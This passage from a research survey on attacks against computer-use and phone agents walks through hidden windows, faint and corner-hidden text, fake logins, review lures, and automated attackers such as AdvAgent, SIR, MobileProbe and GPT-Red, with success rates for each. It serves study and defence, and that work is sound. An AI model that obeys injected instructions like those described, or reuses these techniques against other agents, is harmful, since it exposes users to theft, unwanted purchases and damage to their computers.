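Xu placed the hidden window where Claude tends to click, and Qwen clicked 5 to 20 pixels below its edge, so Qwen's 0% in the second row doesn't show that it noticed the attack. Xu expects that moving the window would make the attack work on Qwen, but didn't test this. Position mattered in the first attack too. Claude's click never landed on a small banner in the corner of the screen or on a dialog in the middle, although the dialog often stopped Claude from continuing.

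The full-screen window is the least impressive result, because any click would have landed on it. The invisible layer is more worrying because the page looked identical before and after the change, yet the agent's click sent the order form to the attacker's address.

### Ordinary updates cause the same failure

Screens also change with no attacker present. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026), an agent had to click a moving balloon. It succeeded in all 100 trials when the balloon paused while the agent decided, and in none when the balloon kept moving at eight pixels per second. The model had identified the balloon correctly, and the click arrived before the deadline.

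*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one agent based 17.4% of its steps on an outdated screen during ordinary desktop tasks. The agent still completed about two thirds of the tasks, so it must often have succeeded despite these steps. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate using a stricter measure. It describes a Microsoft Research interface that rejects an action if its target or the window layout no longer matches. In ordinary use, 88 of 10,783 calls (0.8%) produced errors of this kind.

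An advertisement that loads late can move a button in exactly the same way as a malicious pop-up, but an attacker chooses what appears, where and when. Ordinary updates usually appear where they do no harm, so their frequency is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed. We can use it to work out how often a defence that reacts to every change would interrupt legitimate work.

### Checking again before acting

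The obvious defence is to inspect the interface immediately before the click and cancel the action if something relevant has changed. The harness has to do this, because Jiang and colleagues saw no measurable improvement when they only instructed the agent to be careful about page updates.

Their own check runs inside the browser. While the model is generating the next action, the check records changes to the page's structure, text and selected attributes, and to the size of visible elements. If it has recorded any change before the agent acts, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added the check to one of the ten agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case failed at least once without the check, and none failed with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

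Despite this success, the check may never let the agent act on a page that keeps changing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and live widgets will cause unnecessary alerts. They measured how often the failures occurred, which doesn't show how many legitimate tasks the agent could still finish. A hostile page could also change constantly to stop the agent from working. Because the monitors watch only the page, they would miss a desktop window that opens on top of the browser.

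Xu's check works outside the browser and compares the desktop before and after the model's reasoning. It has three layers, any of which can stop the action:

| Layer | Stops the action if | Detects by itself | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area around the click | A square of 160 by 160 pixels falls below 0.92 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical | All hidden windows that appear over the button; two thirds of full-screen windows | Banners and dialogs elsewhere; invisible changes |
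| Rest of the screen | More than 0.2% of pixels change noticeably | All banners, dialogs and full-screen windows | Changes confined to the area around the click; invisible changes |
| List of open windows | A new window has a suspicious word in its title, such as "warning" | Dialogs | Windows that were already open but hidden; changes inside a web page |

Together, the defense layers stopped all 180 visible attacks on Claude, 135 with new windows and 45 with hidden ones, and added less than 0.1 seconds per action. They stopped only 1 of 45 attacks that used an invisible layer on the web page, and they caught that one only because an unrelated animation had changed some pixels.

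Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but with so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. Harmless changes scored at least 0.97 for similarity and the hidden-window attack averaged 0.54, but some attacks across the three models scored as high as 0.89, just below the cut-off. An attacker who made the false button look more like the real one might avoid detection.

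A later test without attackers suggests that false alarms are a problem on pages that change often. Su and colleagues rebuilt Xu's check and tried it on 49 tasks involving such pages, including live dashboards and games. Success fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with their larger model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with the smaller one. The size of the drop is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs, and results varied by several points between runs. Su and colleagues give a plausible cause, which is that comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. The check did not reduce success on ordinary desktop tasks, where the screen changes less.

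### Smarter checks and what to do after an alarm

Su and colleagues instead use a second, much smaller AI model that continuously watches the screen for events such as a new dialog or a missing target. It can interrupt the main model's reasoning or cancel its action. This raised success on the changing web pages from 39.5% to 44.2% for the larger agent and left it unchanged for the smaller agent. Among actions aimed at a specific target, the share that went ahead after the target had changed fell from 15.9% to 3.6% when the watcher could cancel actions. The tests included no attackers, who could try to deceive the watcher too, since it is also a model that reads the screen.

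The interface in *Hybrid Computer Use* checks identity instead of appearance. If the agent names an element, the interface looks it up again just before acting and does not substitute another element with a similar name. If the agent gives coordinates, the interface compares the size, order and position of the open windows with those in the last screenshot. It repeats the check before each action in a batch, because later actions run longer after the screenshot. But the layout of a web page can change without any window moving, so clicks by coordinates remain exposed to such changes.

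*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) proposes checking the image of the click target and the agent's stated reason separately. Unlike the timing checks, this can catch an agent that has chosen a dangerous or mistaken target even if nothing has changed since the screenshot. Xu points out that someone must first build a collection of permitted targets for each deployment.

Chen and Wang found that restarting the model after an alarm, so that it decides again from a new screenshot, can be worse than keeping the original click, because the second decision takes time too. When the balloon moved at two pixels per second, the original click hit it in all 100 trials, but restarting the model failed every time. At four pixels per second, both approaches always failed. Updating only the click position from the newest screenshot succeeded every time, with a median delay of about a millisecond. Restarting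 worked well when the screen changed once and then stayed still, as when a login code was replaced (98 of 100 trials).

Automatic updating has limits. Chen and Wang wrote a separate update method for each task, and updating the click's position doesn't help if the right action has changed, for example from buying a share to selling it. Updating could also be risky when an attacker is present, because software that moves the click to the newest matching button might move it to a convincing fake. Cancelling the action is slower but safer.

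### The gap that remains

Checking and clicking are still separate steps, and the page can change between them. Jiang and colleagues measured this remaining gap at about 0.13 seconds, compared with around ten seconds for planning. To change the page during the gap, an attacker has to guess when the model will finish planning.

They estimate the attacker's chances with a simple model. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to take any value between a and b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. A change at time t succeeds only if the check has just finished, so that t falls within the next w seconds. If w is shorter than the range of planning times, the attacker's best probability is

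w / (b − a).

With planning times from 10 to 15 seconds, this gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In 1,000 real attempts, changes at a fixed time succeeded twice, and changes at a random time succeeded three times. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is impractical to exploit. That may be true for a single visit, but 1,000 visits to a website from similar agents could still result in two or three successes.

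The protection depends on the agent's timing being unpredictable. By the same formula, the attacker's best chance would rise to 26% if the planning time varied by only half a second. This calls for caution on phones, where Qian and colleagues found gaps stable enough for an attacker to plan around. One agent's average gap was between 5.50 and 5.58 seconds on three tasks, although averages don't show how much individual steps varied.

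Removing the gap completely would require atomic execution, in which the check and the action form one indivisible step. An agent cannot arrange this from outside the browser, because browsers have no general command for it. Jiang and colleagues suggest two additions. The browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the target while it checks and clicks. Or the agent could attach a condition to the click, such as the identity and position of the intended button, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. Similarly, an agent on a phone could address a tap to a particular button in a particular app, and Android would discard the tap if another app had come to the front.

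Even then, the condition would protect only the details it included. The price can change while the button stays the same, so for a purchase the condition would have to include the price and the seller. The shop's server would also have to enforce the condition, because freezing the page in the browser does not stop the server from charging a different amount.

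## Which further routes do phones open?

Android isolates apps from each other, so an ordinary app cannot read another app's screen or press its buttons. A phone agent has to do both. Agents that phone makers preinstall, such as Samsung's Bixby, have privileged access to the operating system. Third-party agents have to use channels built for other purposes, and other apps on the phone can sometimes read or alter what passes through them.

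Many third-party agents run on a computer and control the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool programmers use to test apps. The user turns on debugging mode and connects the phone by cable or Wi-Fi. The agent copies each screenshot to the computer over this connection and sends back taps, swipes and typed text.

The other borrowed channel is the accessibility service, which lets screen readers read and operate other apps. Google Play's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits apps from using it to plan and carry out actions autonomously unless their main purpose is to help people with disabilities, so general-purpose assistants don't qualify. The rule covers only apps in Google's store, so it can't fully explain why research projects use ADB, but it leaves commercial developers few alternatives.

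Google is building a dedicated channel, AppFunctions, through which apps offer specific functions to agents. According to Android Developers' *The Intelligent OS*, Google's Gemini assistant can already use it for calendars, notes and tasks. With this channel, agents would no longer need to borrow a debugging tool, but it would not stop prompt injection. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) points out that Android verifies which app makes a request, but not where the request's content came from. An agent could still send a message that it copied from an advertisement.

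### Two attack surfaces and seven attacks

In July 2026, Zhang, Xie and colleagues described two attack surfaces of third-party phone agents in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*. One is screen perception, because a screenshot can contain things that people don't see. The other is the channels the agents borrow to carry screenshots, commands and typed text. The researchers tested seven attacks on five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. For all seven, they assumed that the user had installed a malicious app.

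| Attack | How it works | Permission the app needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text | A nearly transparent layer adds text to the screen | Display over other apps | Models read the text in 18 to 20 of 20 trials |
| Hidden corners | Text sits behind the display's rounded corners or camera cut-out | Display over other apps | All five agents read it |
| Fake login | A copy of the login screen covers the real app | Accessibility | All five entered the password every time |
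| Altered screenshot | The app rewrites the image file before the computer copies it | Shared storage | Worked on four agents in 19 or 20 of 20 trials |
| Intercepted typing | The app listens to the messages that carry text to the phone's keyboard | None | Worked on three agents every time |
| Recorded typing | The app reads text as the agent enters it | Accessibility | Worked on all five every time |
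| Command on the computer | The agent copies text from the screen that makes the computer run a command | Depends on how the text reaches the screen | Worked on four agents every time |

The tests of faint text and hidden corners measured only whether the model could read the text, not whether it obeyed. The faint text in those tests was a harmless sentence with no instruction. Zhang, Xie and colleagues did get AppAgent to obey in one demonstration that combined three attacks. Faint text contained an instruction to wait three seconds, which gave the malicious app more time to alter the next screenshot. The altered screenshot contained an instruction to type text that included a command, and the computer ran the command. It only created a file, but an attacker could have used the same route to take over the computer.

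The altered screenshot exploits another check-to-use gap. The image stays in shared storage for 50 to 500 milliseconds before the computer copies it, and the malicious app looks for it every 5 to 10 milliseconds. MobA avoids the problem by sending the image straight to the computer. Open-AutoGLM avoids a different attack by encoding text so that the computer doesn't run it as a command, and AppAgent and AppAgentX avoid another because they don't use the keyboard messages that the malicious app intercepts. Three of the four attacks on borrowed channels failed against at least one agent, which suggests that developers could fix much of this with ordinary programming, although Zhang, Xie and colleagues regard the vulnerabilities as fundamental flaws in the design of such agents.

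Getting the developers to do so may be harder. Zhang, Xie and colleagues contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba, but it was unclear whether the companies' security teams were responsible for the open-source projects. The projects' pages offered no private way to report a vulnerability, so the researchers used public contacts and third-party reporting services. They report no replies or fixes.

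### Text that people overlook

Faint text works because the model receives the colour values of the pixels, however small the differences between them. Black text at 3% opacity on a white background changes each value by about 8 out of 255, which is also the limit in some of the computed image attacks described earlier. Unlike those attacks, this one doesn't require the model's weights, because the changes form ordinary letters. The assumption that people can't see text below about 5% opacity comes from research on vision, not from a test with phone users.

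Hidden corners exploit the difference between the display and the screenshot. The display has rounded corners, but the screenshot is a full rectangle. For a corner of radius R, the hidden strip at a distance y from the top edge has a width of

w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²).

On a Google Pixel 4, R is 132 pixels, so at 12 pixels from the top, the strip is about 77 pixels wide. That is wide enough to fit a short command in small print.

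*Not an A11y* tested text that appears only in the accessibility tree, using an app that displayed harmless text and hid an instruction to look up the phone's build number. In 20 trials per model with the MobileRun agent, the attack succeeded 95% of the time with the open model Gemma 4 and 65% with Qwen3.6. Giving the agent screenshots as well made little difference, with 16 successes in 20 trials both with and without them. The screenshots didn't show the hidden instruction, but this mismatch rarely stopped the attack.

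The tree also doesn't fully show who wrote the text. Many apps display web pages inside their own windows, and those pages can contain content from other sites. When Ahn and Lee placed a page from one source inside a page from another, the accessibility data they inspected named only the app that displayed both pages. An agent that trusts a shop's app therefore can't use this data to tell the shop's own page from an advertiser's.

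### Lures in reviews and comments

An attacker who can't get an app onto the phone can still write a review or comment. *MIRAGE*, published in May 2026, tests this on altered screenshots. In 96 screenshots from ten apps, its software finds regions that users fill, such as reviews, messages and profile names. A language model then writes a harmless user request and a lure to suit the region and the attacker's intent. An image editor adds the lure in the app's style. Each of five models sees the altered screenshot and chooses one action, and the attack succeeds if that is the action the attacker wanted.

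The eleven intents include making the agent wait, open an external link, grant a permission or enter text. *MIRAGE* concludes that the attacker's intent matters most, followed by the app and then the choice of model. The table compares average success rates.

| Factor | Lowest average | Highest average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 23.0% (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 30.2% (GPT-4o mini) | 7 points |
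| Ten apps | 20% (TikTok) | 43% (Amazon) | 23 points |
| Eleven intents | 8% (go back) | 72% (wait) | 64 points |

Success clearly depended on what the attacker wanted the agent to do. Lures to wait succeeded 62% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, while lures to go back succeeded at most 12% of the time. Waiting, the easiest action to induce, does little direct harm. Lures to grant a permission succeeded 20% of the time on average, and lures to enter text 19%. Lures to follow an external link succeeded 40% of the time and could lead to a more serious attack, but the test ended after one action.

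The effect of the app is less certain. Amazon had only 59 samples, covering seven of the eleven intents, so its high rate may partly reflect an easier mix of intents. The study also included no test of the same screens without a lure, and because the requests were deliberately ambiguous, an agent might sometimes have taken the attacker's preferred action even without one.

The claim that the model matters little holds only for the models tested. They were GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.5V and three sizes of Qwen3-VL, all well behind the best current models. Even among these five, lures to swipe succeeded 50% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 7% with GLM-4.5V. *Not an A11y* found a much larger difference with an agent called Mobile-Use, where attacks succeeded 75.0% of the time with Gemma 4 and 15.0% with Qwen3.6. Huang and colleagues also found large differences between older and newer models in tests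 on simulated websites.

A lure does not have to look convincing to work. In *MIRAGE*, an AI judge's ratings of the screenshots' realism were almost uncorrelated with attack success (−0.03). Human raters found an earlier set of attacks, AgentHazard, less realistic than those in *MIRAGE*, but the AgentHazard attacks succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often on the three apps that both covered.

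### Choosing the moment

*MIRAGE* puts the lure in front of every model, but a real agent may never open the page that contains it. In *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents never reached the lure in 12.0% to 22.9% of cases when a security expert chose the page in advance. A test with fixed lures would record the agent as safe in these cases, even though it had never faced the attack.

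MobileProbe, published in November 2026, instead chooses the page from the agent's own route. It first lets the agent do the task without an attack, recording each screen, each action and the agent's written reasoning. It then keeps the pages where an outsider could place content. A language model scores each of these pages from 1 to 5 on three questions: how relevant the page is to the attacker's goal, how consequential the agent's next action is, and how close the agent's reasoning already is to what the attacker wants. The average of the three is the page's vulnerability score:

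v = (relevance + consequence + closeness) / 3.

Suppose an attacker wants the agent to order two printer cartridges instead of one. The search results might get invented scores of 3, 2 and 2, averaging 2.3. The product page, where the agent is about to add the cartridge to the basket, might get 5, 4 and 4, averaging 4.3. MobileProbe would therefore place the lure on the product page. In the experiments, this method reduced the share of missed lures to between 3.6% and 6.0%. The remaining misses happened because the same agent can take different routes on different runs.

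MobileProbe then tries lures on the agent for up to 15 rounds, revising them after failures. Jin and colleagues tested it on 83 cases, of which 44 used text in emails, messages, posts and product pages, and 39 used a fake dialog inside an app. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with a separate model for clicking | GUI-Owl 1.5 8B |
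|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates from earlier tests | 6.8 | 8.0 | 34.5 |
| One lure written by a language model | 8.0 | 9.2 | 15.7 |
| MobileProbe, text | 81.8 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| MobileProbe, fake dialogs | 88.9 | 95.7 | 92.3 |
| MobileProbe, all cases | 85.1 | 86.3 | 85.1 |

All the methods used the pages that MobileProbe had chosen, so the large improvement comes from better lures rather than better timing. Without the revisions, the success rate against Gemini fell to 28.5%. Gemini resisted the fixed templates much better than GUI-Owl, a small model that can run on a phone, but this advantage disappeared once the attacker could practise on each agent.

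An attacker posting a single review should expect a much lower success rate, because MobileProbe has to be given the user's task and run the same agent on it repeatedly to find a lure that works. Some attacks also count as successes with little proven harm. A fake dialog counts as soon as the agent presses "Accept". Text meant to disrupt the user's task counts if the task fails, but GUI-Owl failed 73.5% of its tasks even without an attack. Users may not notice the attacks that steal or change data, however. On tasks it could normally complete, the Gemini agent still finished the user's task after 68.1% of such attacks.

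### What each attack requires

The phone attacks range from writing a comment to installing an app with access to everything on the screen. The table also shows what an attacker in each position could do if the user had no agent.

| What the attacker needs | Attacks | What the attacker could do without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A review, post, message or email | *MIRAGE*; MobileProbe's text | Try to persuade the user |
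| Control of an installed app without special permissions | MobileProbe's fake dialogs; hidden accessibility text; intercepted typing; action rebinding | Deceive the user inside that app |
| Permission to display over other apps | Faint text; hidden corners | Cover other apps with misleading content |
| Access to shared storage | Altered screenshots | Read and change shared files |
| Accessibility permission | Fake logins; recorded typing | Read what the user types and operate other apps |

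An agent gives the attacker the most additional power in the first two rows. With action rebinding, for example, an app without special permissions can make purchases through the agent. An app with accessibility permission could already steal passwords that people type, so recording the agent's typing adds little.

Getting an app installed is itself an obstacle for the attacker. For its fake dialogs, MobileProbe assumes that the user has installed an unofficial version of a familiar app, such as one that promises to remove advertisements. Jin and colleagues left out attacks that display content over other apps, because Android does not grant permission for this by default.

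Google has also made the accessibility permission harder to misuse. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes an optional setting, Advanced Protection, that blocks the permission for apps not classed as accessibility tools. Android Authority reported that an earlier test version also withdrew permissions the user had already granted. With the setting off, users could still give the permission to any app. These controls make it harder to fake logins and record typing, but they don't affect lures in reviews, because posting a review needs no permission from the phone's owner.

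## How are attacks found without access to the model?

MobileProbe's lures worked far more often once its software could try each one on the agent, see what happened and rewrite it. Most black-box attackers who search for an attack work this way. In the printer cartridge example, a seller who subscribes to the same agent could set up a copy of the shop page and repeat four steps:

1. Write a new version of the product description.
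2. Give the agent an ordinary shopping task and let it run.
3. Record what the agent did.
4. Revise the description in light of the result and start again.

The seller wants to find the change δ, out of the available changes Δ, that maximises Pr(G | q, δ), the probability that the agent does what the seller wants when the user asks for q. Without the model's weights, the seller has to estimate this probability by running the agent repeatedly. Even 20 runs may be too few, because a description that works 5% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of failing every time, so the seller could easily discard it.

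More detailed feedback makes the search faster. If the seller can see the agent's clicks and written reasoning, they can tell whether it overlooked the text, refused to follow it, or tried to follow it and failed. Each of these calls for a different revision of the text. *Learning to Inject* (2026) distinguishes two other kinds of feedback. One is whether the attack succeeded, which an attacker knows wherever they can detect the injected action, as a seller can detect a sale. The other is whether the agent also finished the user's own task, which the attacker can usually learn only in a test environment they control.

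### AdvAgent, an early trained attacker

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to write attacks, using only whether each attack on the target agent succeeded as feedback. Each attack was text hidden in a web page's code, so the page looked the same. The text was meant to change one detail of the agent's next action, for example to make it buy shares in NVIDIA instead of Microsoft. Only someone who controls the page's code could plant such text.

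The researchers chose 440 tasks recorded on real websites and set 200 aside for testing. For each of the other 240, GPT-4 wrote ten attacks, and the researchers tried all of them on the target agent. They then trained a small open model in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate the successful attacks. In the second, it learned from the differences between successes and failures. For a successful text w⁺ and a failed text w⁻, both written for page p, the second stage minimises

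−log σ( β log [ρ(w⁺ | p) / ρ₀(w⁺ | p)] − β log [ρ(w⁻ | p) / ρ₀(w⁻ | p)] ).

Here ρ is the probability that the model writes a given text, and ρ₀ is the same probability at the end of the first stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its first-stage behaviour. The expression falls as the model favours the successful text over the failed one more strongly than it did after the first stage.

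The trained model's attacks succeeded on 97.5% of test steps against an agent running GPT-4V, compared with 69.5% after the first stage alone. Attacks that GPT-4 wrote without feedback succeeded on 64.3%, and hand-written attacks from an earlier study on 45.4%. Small differences in wording mattered a good deal. In one case, changing a single pronoun turned a failed attack into a successful one, a change that a person writing attacks by hand would be unlikely to find.

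The 97.5% success rate is for single steps, with the hidden text placed right after the page element the agent was about to use. When Xu and colleagues moved successful attacks in front of that element, 71.0% still worked. The attacks also transferred poorly to another model. Of 100 that had fooled the GPT-4V agent, only 18 fooled the same agent running Gemini 1.5, although attacks trained directly against Gemini succeeded on 99.8% of steps. The method therefore needed few queries by later standards, but an attacker had to be able to query the target model.

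### RedTeamCUA: from a forum comment to the computer

AdvAgent was tested on saved pages, where a wrong step harms nobody, so its results don't show how often an attack would do real damage. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) introduces a testbed to measure this. (Liao is also the first author of *EIA*, the attack with invisible form fields.) The agent operates a complete Linux desktop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers can reset after each run. Its browser opens private copies of a forum, a workplace chat site and a shared file store.

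In a typical test, the user asks the agent to install a program by following advice on the forum. The attacker has posted a comment there telling the agent to first do something harmful on the user's computer, such as deleting a system folder or stopping a security service. The attacker can post text only where ordinary users can. The researchers combined nine harmless tasks with 24 harmful goals and four variants of the wording, giving 864 tests. All use one fixed template, with the call for attention and the false prerequisite mentioned earlier. Such a template needs no queries to the model, but models can learn to recognise it.

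Programs check the state of the computer afterwards to see whether an attack succeeded, and a separate AI judge decides whether the agent tried to carry it out. Each test counts as a success if any of three runs succeeds. GPT-4o tried to carry out the attack in 92.5% of tests and succeeded in 66.2%, while a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent tried in 64.4% and succeeded in 42.9%. Attacks on OpenAI's Operator had the lowest success rate, 7.6%, assuming the user stops the agent whenever it asks about a harmful step. The rate was 30.9% with a user who approves everything.

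These runs started on the page with the malicious comment, so that agents with poor navigation would not look safe because they got lost. The researchers also ran 50 tests from the beginning of the task, using the attacks that had worked best before. The attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100% to 50%, partly because it often failed to reach the right page. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, rarely got lost, and attacks on it succeeded in 83% of tests. With Opus 4.6 the rate was 50%, and in every test where the attack failed, the model had recognised the injection. Better navigation had made the attacks more effective, and the newer model's ability to recognise injections offset some of that increase.

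### SIR: revising the attack after each failure

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed template with comments that a language model writes for each case. The study drew 50 forum cases at random from RedTeamCUA and allowed up to ten attempts at each, stopping at the first success. After each failure, the language model examines the record of the run, identifies what stopped the attack and saves a general lesson that guides later attempts on all cases.

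An attempt counts as a success only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and finishes the user's task in the same run. If U is the set of runs that complete the user's task, the attacker is trying to maximise Pr(G ∩ U | q, δ). Programs check both conditions by inspecting files, services and permissions, so the result doesn't depend on an AI judge, which could be fooled. This standard is stricter than RedTeamCUA's and selects the attacks a user is least likely to notice, because the requested work gets done. It excluded few attacks, since the agent also finished the user's task in 87.5% to 100% of the cases where it carried out the attacker's goal, depending on the model.

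The table shows the percentage of the 50 cases in which each method succeeded. It includes two other automated attacks, MUZZLE and StepJack. MUZZLE revises its text separately for each case, while StepJack splits the harmful goal into innocent-looking steps spread over several linked posts.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 16 | 4 | 0 |
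| MUZZLE | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| StepJack | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| SIR without lessons from failures | 34 | 10 | 8 |
| SIR | 54 | 24 | 28 |

Gemini would have seemed immune if tested only with the fixed template. However, the jump from 0% to 28% comes partly from allowing up to ten attempts. Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating the template would only reproduce the same text. But an agent can respond differently to the same text, so repetition might have raised the template's score too. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both versions had up to ten attempts. There, the lessons from failures added 14 to 20 percentage points.

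The template's 16% against Opus 4.6 is lower than the 50% in the RedTeamCUA study, probably mainly because that study picked the 50 cases that had worked best on earlier agents. Neither figure measures the model's general vulnerability. With 50 cases, the uncertainty is also large, and the 24% for Opus 4.8 is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%.

Xiong and colleagues then tested whether the lessons would carry over to a task the attacker had not practised on. They froze the lessons and tried 50 new cases built around a different user request, with a single attempt at each. The lessons raised the success rate from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. This is the best evidence that the attacker had learned something general, because extra attempts can't explain the difference. But the test was narrow, since the original 50 cases used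 only two user requests, the new ones used only one, and every attack was a comment on the same forum.

An attacker facing Opus 4.8 or Gemini also succeeded more often when given either of two lessons learned against Opus 4.6. Success rose from 10% to 16% with one lesson and 14% with the other on Opus 4.8, and from 8% to 18% and 12% on Gemini. The gains are two to five extra successes out of 50, so they suggest that lessons transfer between models but don't establish how well.

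SIR's attacker sees every screen and action, any reasoning the service returns, and whether the attack succeeded, but not the model's weights, output probabilities or hidden reasoning. A real attacker could obtain most of what this attacker sees by running the same agent on a copy of the forum, which mainly requires money. Running the agent cost about $5 per attempt for Opus 4.8 and $0.50 for Gemini, while writing the comment cost about two cents.

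A search that uses only the agent's responses can outperform one that uses the model's weights. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared the two on 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo, where agents call functions instead of operating a screen. In the black-box search, one language model writes several versions of an attack, another scores the agent's response to each from 1 to 10 to give credit for partial progress, and the search continues from the promising versions. It succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 24.1% for an attack computed from the model's gradients. The paper attributes the gap to the gradient method being unstable when computing time is limited. The black-box search succeeded in only about 5% of attempts against GPT-5, and attacks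 computed on small open models did not transfer to it.

### A public competition

People can also search for attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, which AI developers and government institutes helped design. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about once in 31 attempts. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call functions, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved computer use. The published rates leave out four scenarios from a preliminary round.

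An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and an AI judge checked the reply. Participants could watch how the agent responded and revise their text as often as they liked before asking for a verdict.

They also knew much more than an ordinary attacker would. They saw the whole conversation up to where their text would appear and knew the exact action they had to cause, down to details such as which email the agent should mark as read. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind, which have only one chance to work. The organisers also asked for extra filters to be switched off and ran most models without extended reasoning, which may have made some of them easier to attack than the products people use. But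 the rates leave out some attacks that did cause harm, because the rule about concealment excluded them.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. In the eight computer-use scenarios, 3.13% of attempts succeeded overall, with 16.2% against Gemini and 1.1% against Opus 4.5. Both models were more vulnerable there than in the function-calling scenarios, where the rates were 8.9% for Gemini and 0.6% for Opus 4.5, but eight scenarios are too few to say much about GUI agents in general.

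The organisers then selected 2,679 successful attacks, which later became the basis of a benchmark, and tried them on every model. Attacks that had worked on a strong model usually worked on weaker ones. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models in this test, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hofer and colleagues likewise failed to transfer attacks from small models to GPT-5. An attacker therefore gains little by practising on a weak model, but can probably reuse an attack found on the strongest model widely.

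Part of this pattern may arise because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, so some attacks had in effect already been tested on several models. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks from a single participant worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks often failed on a second try, even on the model they had originally beaten.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

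Reinforcement learning rewards a model for attempts that succeed, which makes similar attempts more likely. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained this way to produce attacks for training its own models. The attacker receives a reward when its text makes another model do something harmful. The models it attacks train at the same time and receive a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their task. As they improve, the attacker has to find new methods. An attacker trained against only one model tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained it against many models.

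Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red can test drafts on the target and get back the full run, scores from judging models and often the target's output probabilities, which most outsiders could not get. Wallace and colleagues tested another attacking model and found that, for the same number of queries, revising one attack step by step succeeded more often than making independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

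Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-Red on the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, without special training or practice, did about as well as the human participants, and GPT-Red did much better. They caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. GPT-Red's training included web pages shown as screenshots, in which the attacker controlled a limited area such as a banner or a comment, but the comparison with people doesn't show how well it does on those.

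GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had good inside information, including a description of the agent, but it practised on a simulation and did not need to practise on the real machine. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order.

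The methods differ in what they require from the target:

| Method | Feedback from the target | Attempts on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template (RedTeamCUA) | None | None before the attack |
| Training on a batch of results (AdvAgent) | Success or failure | 10 for each of 240 training tasks |
| Search guided by a language model (SIR) | Screens, actions, visible reasoning and outcome | Up to 10 per case |
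| Human red-teaming (the competition) | The agent's response, and a verdict on request | About 31 per success |
| Reinforcement learning (GPT-Red) | Full runs, scores and often output probabilities | No total published; the training took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model |

These numbers don't rank the methods by efficiency, because the targets and the definitions of success differ. They do show that a trained attacker, which can be used on new targets, takes a lot of resources to produce, while a search like SIR's needs few to start but more for each new case.

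### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

A low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attacker is weak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports results for two attackers on the same tests. Both are versions of Shade, a tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. The newer version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded against models using extended reasoning, without Anthropic's additional detectors for injected instructions.

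| Model | Earlier Shade | Longer-trained Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 19.47 |

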